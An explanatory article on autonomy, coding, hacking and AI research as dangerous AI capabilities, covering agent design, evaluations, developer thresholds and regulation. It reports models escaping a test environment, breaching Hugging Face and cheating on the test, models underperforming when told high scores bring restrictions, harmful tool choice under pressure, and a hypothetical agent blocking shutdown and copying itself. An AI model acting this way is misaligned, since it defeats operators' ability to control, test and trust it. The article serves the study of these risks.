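# Autonomous research, code execution and network penetration as dangerous AI capabilities

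## What is a dangerous capability, and what separates an agent from a chatbot?

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is an ability that would let an AI system cause, or help people cause, harm on a very large scale. The term is mostly applied to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that learn patterns from large amounts of text, images and other data and can then do many different jobs, from translation to programming. Most people know these systems as chatbots, but safety researchers, AI companies and governments also study what the same technology can do besides chat. Four abilities that need little or no physical equipment stand out: carrying out research, working for long periods without help, writing and running code, and breaking into computer networks.

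In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno counts an AI skill as dangerous when it weakens a barrier that had kept a particular actor from causing a particular harm. In Musheno's account, the actor needs expertise, money, equipment and access before the harm becomes feasible, and AI can supply some of what is missing. A model that explains uranium enrichment barely helps a novice, who has no centrifuges or fissile material. A state with a civilian nuclear industry may already have both, so the same explanation could help it more. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an ability could lead to a harm, and without one it is hard to say whether a high test score is cause for concern.

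### One request, handled twice

Suppose a small business has a program that adds up invoices, and since last week the totals have been wrong. Someone pastes the code into a chatbot and asks where the fault is. The chatbot returns text that gives a likely cause and perhaps a corrected version of ten lines. Even excellent advice changes nothing until somebody acts on it. The person has to find the right file, put in the new lines, run the program, notice that it now crashes on refunds, and take the error message back to the chatbot.

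An agent gets the same request, access to the folder and permission to run commands. It opens the files and runs the program's tests, which programmers write to check that each part gives the right answer. One test fails. The agent reads the code behind the failure, edits it and runs the tests again. A different test now fails because the refund code relied on the old behaviour, so the agent reads that file too, fixes it and runs the tests a third time. They all pass, and the agent stops.

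This cycle of reading, acting, observing and correcting is the agent loop, and the software behind it can be very simple. Schluntz and Zhang, in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, describe agents as typically just language models that use tools in a loop and respond to feedback. They stress that each pass should return a real result, such as test output, so that the next step is based on what happened rather than what the model predicted. Developers often add a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of passes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, calls coding agents brute-force tools for finding solutions because they can run the code they write, correct errors and try experiments.

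Schluntz and Zhang also warn that errors compound. An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right and never notices a mistake will finish a 100-step job without error only about 37 percent of the time. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, the figure rises to about 90 percent. These figures treat steps as independent, which real steps are not, but they show why the observing part of the loop matters so much. Programming suits agents well because automated tests can catch broken code without a person looking.

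### Model, scaffold, tools and permissions

The model is the trained network. On its own it takes in text or images and produces text, but it cannot open a file. The scaffold is ordinary software around the model that carries out the actions the model requests. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, for instance to run the tests, the scaffold runs the command on a real computer and adds the result to the model's next input. Tools are the things the scaffold can operate for the model, such as a web browser, a command line or a file that serves as memory. Permissions determine what the tools may do, including whether the agent may edit files or only read them, reach the internet, spend money or open accounts.

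*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to guide, uses GPT-5 and ChatGPT to illustrate the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Putting the same model in a different scaffold creates a different system, but *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (UK government, 2023) notes that the scaffold doesn't change the model itself. The same model can therefore run in a customer-service chat, where it can only answer, and in an agent with a cloud-computing account, where it has at least the opportunity to start up new machines.

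The line between a chatbot and an agent is blurry in practice, since a chatbot that searches the web already uses a tool. Systems vary in how much of the next step the model decides and how much power it has to carry that step out. Schluntz and Zhang call a system an agent only if the model directs its own process, and a workflow if programmers have fixed the sequence of steps in advance.

Small details of the scaffold can change the results substantially. While building a coding agent, Schluntz and Zhang's team found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths (addresses that depend on which folder the agent is currently in) once it had moved out of the starting folder. They changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes disappeared, although the model was the same. An ability therefore belongs to a model with a particular scaffold, set of tools and budget. *The 2026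 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) asks evaluators to document the system version, the environment and their efforts to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation).

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Two agents may both be able to delete a customer database but differ in propensity if one asks first and the other deletes it whenever that is the quickest way to free disk space. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, makes a similar distinction between the tasks a model can complete and the behaviours it may show while completing them.

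Test scores can confuse capability with propensity, because a model that has the skill to pass a test may still fail by being too cautious to use it. In standard testing theory, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so it never falls as ability increases. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a hump-shaped curve for propensities, because too much of a tendency can cause failure as easily as too little. In its example of risk aversion, the chance of success is about one half at −3 (reckless) and at 1 (paralysed), and reaches 100% in between.

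Equally skilled models can also behave differently. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which tests models as criminals in a simulated world, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 executed each move almost equally well but differed widely in their tendency to do excess harm. The paper warns that a buyer who picks a model as the safer choice because of its lower danger score has done nothing about its tendencies, which further training or a stronger scaffold may bring out.

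An AI system can be prone to harmful actions before it has the skill to carry them out. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests for this tendency with 5,874 scenarios. Each gave an agent two tools that could finish its assignment, one safe and one harmful, and an explicit warning against the harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors while the scenario applied pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0 percent for turning to the harmful tool. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent when the experimenters gave the harmful tool an innocent name but left its function and the warnings unchanged. The models could not have carried out such actions unaided, because the harmful tools were simulations that did the work for them. The experimenters designed the scenarios to provoke bad choices, so the percentages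 are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

Conversely, a very capable system may do no harm. A software company might use an agent that excels at finding security flaws to search a copy of its own product, on a machine with no network connection. Its engineers then repair the flaws the agent finds. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a system to escape human control: sufficient capability, harmful tendencies, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do damage. The company's agent meets only the first. This is somewhat reassuring, but permissions can change quickly, and a new version of the model may have different tendencies.

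### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse occurs when people direct an AI system to cause harm. For example, a criminal gang might tell an agent to break into a hospital's network and lock its records for ransom. The agent can do this without malfunctioning. Because the gang supplies the intent, a model with no harmful propensity can still do the harm if it has the skill and complies with the request.

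Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. For example, an agent told to keep a service running might block its operators' attempts to shut it down and copy itself to machines they do not know about. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. By that standard, an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 was at most a partial case. During an internal cybersecurity test, models escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, against their operators' intentions. According to Musheno's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models also obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

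The two categories overlap. Someone may deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, or release a highly autonomous agent and then be unable to recall it. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Developers can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse criminal requests and by checking who its customers are. Those measures do little to stop an agent from taking a harmful shortcut nobody asked for, so operators have to rely on close monitoring and tight permissions in that case.

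### Testing with the safeguards off

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. The simplest kind is an exam with known answers. For agents, testers set practical tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network (a cyber range), and count how often the agent succeeds. An uplift study instead compares how well people perform with the AI system against how well others perform without it.

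Developers train commercial models to refuse certain requests, and may add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. These safeguards make it hard to measure what a model can do. If it declines 48 of 50 hacking tasks, it can score at most 4 percent, however skilled it is. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the refusals, or have the developer turn the filters off. Casper and colleagues add that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so evaluations tend to underestimate risk. Removing refusals corrects part of that bias, as does giving the model tools. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such evaluations, reports the refusal rate alongside the harmfulness of the answers a model does give, because the harmfulness score alone doesn't show how often the model complies.

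Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it could do for someone who has got past them, such as a thief who has stolen the model, a user who has found a wording that defeats the refusals, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and retrains it. The result is also relevant to loss of control, because an agent that strays during an ordinary task may never receive a request of the kind it was trained to refuse. Measuring what the public can get from the product on sale requires a separate test with all safeguards on. The two results may differ less than a high refusal rate suggests. Casper and colleagues cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems, though that total is little evidence of how hard it was to get the most dangerous requests through.

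Success in such a test is also better evidence than failure. An agent that breaks into the practice network has shown that it can, unless it tricked the scoring. One that fails may have had a poor scaffold or may have held back. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower than usual when the experimenters told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Tests of propensity are even less reliable, because a model that detects a test can behave well while it lasts but cannot fake a skill it lacks in the same way. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, saw so many signs that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 recognised that it was being tested that it did not consider its own results reliable evidence of how well the model's conduct matches human intentions.

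### The four abilities and how they depend on one another

Writing and running code means producing a program, executing it, reading the output and fixing any errors. It is the most basic of the four, since nearly everything an agent does on a computer is a command or a program.

Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long task without a person supplying each step. It includes making a plan, keeping track of progress and recovering when something breaks. Coding skill helps because an agent can write quick checks of its own work and catch errors before they pile up. Autonomy also makes the other abilities more dangerous, because many copies of a model can work at once without being limited by how much time human experts have to guide them.

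Breaking into networks means exploiting weaknesses in computer systems to gain access without the owner's permission. Security professionals do the same thing with permission and call it penetration testing. An intrusion usually takes several stages, from studying the target and getting a foothold to gaining wider privileges and moving between machines, so it requires coding skill and persistence over many steps. All of it happens on computers, where an attempt either works or fails. According to Musheno, this and training that favours easily checked skills explain why AI has advanced faster in cyberattack than in biological or nuclear weapons work, where the need for materials and laboratories is still an obstacle.

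Research means choosing a question, designing and running experiments, and working out what the results mean. Research on AI itself is the main concern here because its experiments are largely programs, which an agent can run without a laboratory. It requires coding, autonomy and some judgement about which questions are worth asking, which no test suite can provide. Research is also the only one of the four abilities that can improve the others. An agent that finds a better way to train models may help produce a successor that codes better, works longer unaided and is better at breaking into networks.

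## Which abilities are on the danger lists, and where are the thresholds set?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included hacking and technology research among six "superpowers" in *Superintelligence* (2014), long before any AI system was much good at either. He asked how a machine far more intelligent than people could gain power over them, starting with only a computer. Hacking would let a confined system break out and seize other computers, money or infrastructure, while social manipulation would let it persuade its keepers to release it. Economic productivity would let it buy resources it could not seize, and technology research would let it build weapons or surveillance systems. Strategizing would help it reach distant goals against intelligent opponents. A system capable of intelligence amplification, the skill of improving its own mind, could use it to develop the other five.

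Bostrom was reasoning about a machine that did not exist, and he gave no thresholds or tests. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, gives testers a list of nine abilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. The paper defines extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of society. Shevlane and colleagues asked what abilities a model would need to cause such harm, whether because a person misused it or because it had the wrong aims.

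Cyber-offence and weapons acquisition are on the list because they do damage directly. Deception and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) are on it because they would help a model hide the damage it could do. Self-proliferation covers escaping, earning money and renting computers to run more copies, so it still includes Bostrom's economic productivity. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or its aims are bad. They added that a model need not have every ability itself, since it might get a missing one from a person or another AI system.

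The first practical tests came from ARC Evals, a small non-profit team now called METR, which examined early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Megan Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents from these models and gave them 12 tasks, from finding a password in a folder of files to setting up another language model on a new server. The team chose tasks that an AI system would have to manage to sustain and copy itself without human help. The agents finished only the easiest ones. Developers found this reassuring at the time, and the tasks also gave them a way to test models for a listed ability.

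Developers used judgement to choose which abilities to list, and most published little of their reasoning. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to fill that gap with explicit criteria. An ability had to have a plausible route to harm, need safeguards that take a long time to prepare, and carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. It also had to be testable in principle and likely to arrive fairly soon.

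By these standards, Karnofsky considered AI research an obvious candidate. The top teams had a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and a model that could replace them might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. He listed no other kind of automated research because AI research could serve as an early warning for the rest. On hacking, he cited the 2017 NotPetya attack, which did an estimated $10 billion in damage, and thought it plausible that many more software flaws of the quality it exploited could push annual losses into the tens of billions. But he noted that defenders could use the same skill to fix flaws first, and he rated the case for hacking as probably weaker than for some other entries.

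### The developers' thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm. Critical means that it creates a new way of causing such harm, with "no ready precedent". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It was still applying the April 2025 text in late October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

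The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July 2026 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in positions of trust and for automated research. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Amazon's framework has three thresholds. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) sets them out and applies them to one of the company's models. The table omits the weapons thresholds and shortens the wording, except in quotation marks.

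| Ability | Developer and level | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the finding and exploiting of flaws useful in real operations | Tight security; safeguards against misuse before release, and against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| Cyber offence | OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems"; or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
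| Cyber offence | Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | A reviewed safety case before release; tighter security |
| Cyber offence | Amazon, in Krishna and colleagues | Lets a non-expert find and exploit high-value flaws beyond what public tools and research allow | No release without suitable safeguards |
| AI research | OpenAI, High | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant, compared with 2024 | Tight security |
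| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent; or a generation's progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | A halt to further development, on the same terms as for cyber offence |
| AI research | Anthropic | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Planned work on security, monitoring and alignment, with published reports; outside review in some cases |
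| AI research | Google DeepMind | Speeds up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates; or could automate any Google team working on AI capabilities at similar cost | A reviewed safety case, also before large-scale internal use; tighter security |
| AI research | Amazon, in Krishna and colleagues | Replaces human researchers and fully automates the making of frontier models that pose severe risk | No release without suitable safeguards |
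| Manipulation | Google DeepMind | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm at severe scale | A reviewed safety case before release |

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an exploit is a working method of breaking in through a flaw. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

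Most of these thresholds take effect when a company wants to release a model, but OpenAI's Critical level also applies during development, because a model that can defeat well-protected systems could attack the company's own. OpenAI gives a similar reason even for the High level in cybersecurity. A model at that level that could also work alone for long periods might get around the sandboxes and monitors meant to contain it, and the company would then lose its means of tracking every other risk.

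The 2025 text did not specify what safeguards would meet a Critical standard, which left a gap in the promise to halt at Critical. A critic pointed this out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and it became a practical problem in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an unreleased model. It tightened isolation and monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training already met the new controls, but a significant number of other jobs remained paused.

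So development slowed but did not stop. Whether this kept the promise depends on when the Critical standard counts as specified, which OpenAI itself decided. On 1 September, after more evaluations, the company rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*. By late October it had given the same rating to a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which it released to subscribers and developers at half the price of its predecessor, with the protections it had built for Astra. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical, but it must first satisfy itself that the safeguards are good enough.

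Anthropic's threshold for AI research has changed more than once. The company rewrote its policy in February 2026, then issued a clearer definition in April after readers said parts of the wording were unclear. The second half of that definition concerns a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, or a ninefold gain overall. Because these gains multiply, one year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This is much more than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the work need not bring twice the progress. Anthropic compares the new rate both with what it would have expected and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Whether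 its models have reached this level is disputed.

OpenAI sets its Critical threshold for AI research at a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling. The two companies measure different things (OpenAI uses the calendar time between generations of models), so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, the same acceleration could plausibly cross Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's.

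### What the laws add

European and Californian rules base a developer's duties on the size of its model and let the developer set the ability thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers of such models can meet their duties. It names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the code define their own risk tiers, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must explain in advance what they will do at each tier, and should not go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

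California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use, and must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A company can therefore be fined for failing to follow its own published threshold, even though the state had no part in setting it.

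Lawmakers took much of this method from the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says company frameworks served as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Some developers now write a separate document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis. The newer document uses one name for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, although the two laws define them differently.

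### What the lists share and what has dropped off them

Only weapons capable of mass casualties appear in all four developers' frameworks and both sets of rules. All four developers set a threshold for automated AI research, but it isn't a harm in its own right under either set of rules. The European code includes it among the abilities that assessors should examine, because it could contribute to other risks. Cyber offence is in both sets of rules and in the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, but Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. A model that breaks into networks could still fall under that policy's threshold for misaligned systems if it might sabotage Anthropic's own work.

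None of the texts has a separate threshold for writing and running code, presumably because it is the ordinary skill customers pay for. The texts cover it only when it amounts to hacking or AI research. Autonomy appears mainly as a condition within other thresholds, such as OpenAI's "without human intervention" or California's lack of meaningful oversight. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a "research category", which means it studies the ability but has set no threshold for it. However, a model rated High or Critical in another area must have a report on its safeguards against misalignment.

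Autonomous replication was more prominent at first. Anthropic included early signs of it among its thresholds in 2023, then demoted it to a checkpoint for further testing in 2024. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented machines, but the next version, nine months later, dropped it. In 2025, OpenAI split up its broad "model autonomy" category. It set a threshold for self-improvement but made replication a research category because it judged that the threat models for replication were not mature enough.

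OpenAI also defines replication narrowly, as survival, copying and illegal activity that together cause severe harm without using any ability OpenAI already tracks. A system that hacked its way onto new machines would therefore count under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same skill twice, but leaves little that would count as replication.

The lists differ most clearly on persuasion. OpenAI tracked it in 2023 but removed it in 2025, choosing instead to address it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The same revision introduced five tests for a tracked ability: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow damage to public debate does not fit the last test well. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding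 key risk areas, and warned that OpenAI's change log was incomplete.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests persuasion and self-replication alongside cyber offence, deception and uncontrolled AI research. Karnofsky had also kept persuasion on his list, though he admitted that the harm was hard to put in dollars. He proposed measuring how much an AI-led campaign spends for each vote it changes, and comparing that with the cost per vote of television advertising or canvassing. Persuasion can therefore be measured, at least in part, but developers disagree about whether its harms are sudden and severe enough to belong beside bioweapons.

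### Thresholds that are hard to test

Some thresholds are worded so that even a tester with full access to the model could not tell whether it had reached them. One OpenAI threshold depends on what a "highly performant mid-career research engineer" would have added to the work of every OpenAI researcher, which nobody can directly observe. Google DeepMind's cyber level depends on "additional expected harm", so testers must estimate how many attackers exist, what they want and how well their victims defend themselves, all of which could change even if the model stayed the same.

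Krishna and colleagues define Amazon's cyber threshold by what a non-expert could do with the model's help, but when they report that Nova 2.0 Lite stayed below it, they refer to what *moderately skilled* people could do. The model had shown a marginal improvement in cloud security testing, within 10 percent of a human baseline, but the threshold contains no number to compare this with. Their conclusion may well be right, since the model struggled to turn its analysis of flaws into working attacks. For a model nearer the threshold, the result could depend on whether the attacker is assumed to be a novice or moderately skilled.

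OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold is more concrete, because a tester can check whether an exploit works, but it doesn't define how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be. The speed-up in OpenAI's threshold for AI research is fairly easy to measure, but only after months of rapid progress, and OpenAI labels it a lagging indicator. The threshold's leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, would give an earlier warning but is much harder to define.

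Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that company thresholds left much room for interpretation, and that the tests attached to them were so easy that passing did not show a model had crossed the threshold. This did little harm while models failed the tests. He proposed a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could practically run. For hacking, people as skilled as the staff of a middling state programme would use the model to attack consenting organisations, attempting what only the best intelligence services had managed before. If they succeeded, the developer should assume that the model may well have the dangerous ability. Such tests are slow and expensive, so developers would need cheaper ones for most models.

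Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) define the automation of AI research more precisely in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They count agents as automating most of a laboratory's research and engineering if losing the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. A manager could roughly judge this without agreeing on what a research engineer is. Agents meet the higher threshold if they could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and help from only a handful of people. These thresholds, which bind no company, came from agreement at a workshop of 20 people, and Clymer and colleagues describe them as tools for communication.

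### Developers judge themselves

The developer sets the threshold, runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed it and can change it afterwards. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A board committee oversees these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. These decision-makers are responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety, and a strict reading of the threshold can stop them from releasing a product.

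The record of revisions gives the objection some support. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise unconditionally to meet the recommendations. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI told the press that it was rewriting its framework just as its models were approaching or reaching the top thresholds, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But the changes OpenAI has announced so far add protections, such as closer monitoring and earlier safeguards.

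Anthropic replies that risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if only the careful companies stopped, the least careful would determine how fast the field moves, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. It also argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky defends the companies by arguing that working out a threshold properly might have taken years, while models continued to advance.

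These are fair reasons for revising a threshold, but much weaker ones for letting the company that gains from a release judge whether it has met one. Anthropic largely concedes this, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

Outside checks exist but are patchy. Amazon had METR review its results on AI research and Nemesys Insights review those on weapons, but Krishna and colleagues name no outside reviewer for cyber offence. The Nemesys study, with nearly 800 participants, found that the model stayed below the weapons threshold overall but gave meaningful help in the radiological domain, and Amazon responded with extra filters and monitoring. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*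 (November 2026) describes safety cases and a required review at each stage of a model's development, but the oversight bodies it names are OpenAI's own.

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they see a nearly complete version of its risk report, and they may publish their criticism. A full review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and removes so much from the public report that outsiders could not judge it. Otherwise, a review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to be independent of investors, requests one. About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic calls external review an experiment because no established organisations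 or procedures exist for it. The European code goes further and asks developers to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. California requires no outside audit.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that outsiders, including regulators, cannot see how a company handles AI risk internally, so its public statements are one of the few things they can study. In a companion survey, 272 experts placed dangerous capabilities among the risks likely to do the most severe harm by 2030. Almost none of the 200 large listed companies in the study acknowledged that risk in public documents. The sample leaves out several leading AI developers because they are not publicly listed, so the study is more informative about firms that buy and deploy AI than about those that set thresholds.

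OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common industry limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with developers required to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each successive level. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

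## Why do these abilities matter more than how well a system answers questions?

Perplexity comes close to measuring what makes a good chatbot, but most of the developers' thresholds depend on what a system can get done. The argument for focusing on those abilities is that an agent can act on its own output, while an answer does nothing until a person acts on it. Long tasks also require a reliability that single answers never reveal. An agent sees the results of its actions and can correct its mistakes, and because software is easy to copy, it can attempt the same thing many times.

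### Answers in the hands of novices

To use a chatbot's answer, a person has to understand it, notice if it is wrong, and have the skill and equipment to act on it. If any of these is missing, a better answer may make no difference. Biology is a good test of this because models answer questions about it so well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work.

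*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether such answers help people do laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters. Participants were trained in safety and in using a model, but for the tasks they received only goals, not instructions. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

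The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that access to a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have somewhat reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it.

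Participants with models got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a novice would struggle to catch, and people who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

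This result only moderately supports the idea that answers alone do little. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Experts might also gain more than novices, since they can recognise a bad answer.

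Much of the difficulty was in manual work, which an agent confined to a computer can't do either. When a task happens entirely on a computer, knowing how to do it is much closer to doing it, because an agent can run the commands it writes. The difference between a system that answers questions and one that acts is therefore greatest in coding, hacking and AI research.

### Reliability over many steps

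One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network has 32 steps. If every step has to go right, and success or failure at one does not change the odds at the next, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the attack with probability *p*³². Raising *p* from 95 to 99 percent therefore raises the chance of finishing from about 19 percent to about 72 percent.

On an exam of separate questions, the same two systems would score 95 and 99 percent, and few users would notice the difference. On a 200-step task, the better one would finish 13 percent of the time and the weaker one less than once in 28,000 tries. A small improvement in a model's answers can therefore turn an agent that almost never finishes a long job into one that sometimes does.

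The philosopher Toby Ord turned this reasoning into a testable model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The model assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of work, measured by how long a human would take, so its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. An agent that succeeds on 50 percent of tasks of a given length should then succeed on 80 percent of tasks about a third as long. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that tasks had to be only a quarter to a sixth as long for agents to reach 80 percent. Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If so, agents do better than the model predicts on their longest tasks and worse on their shorter ones.

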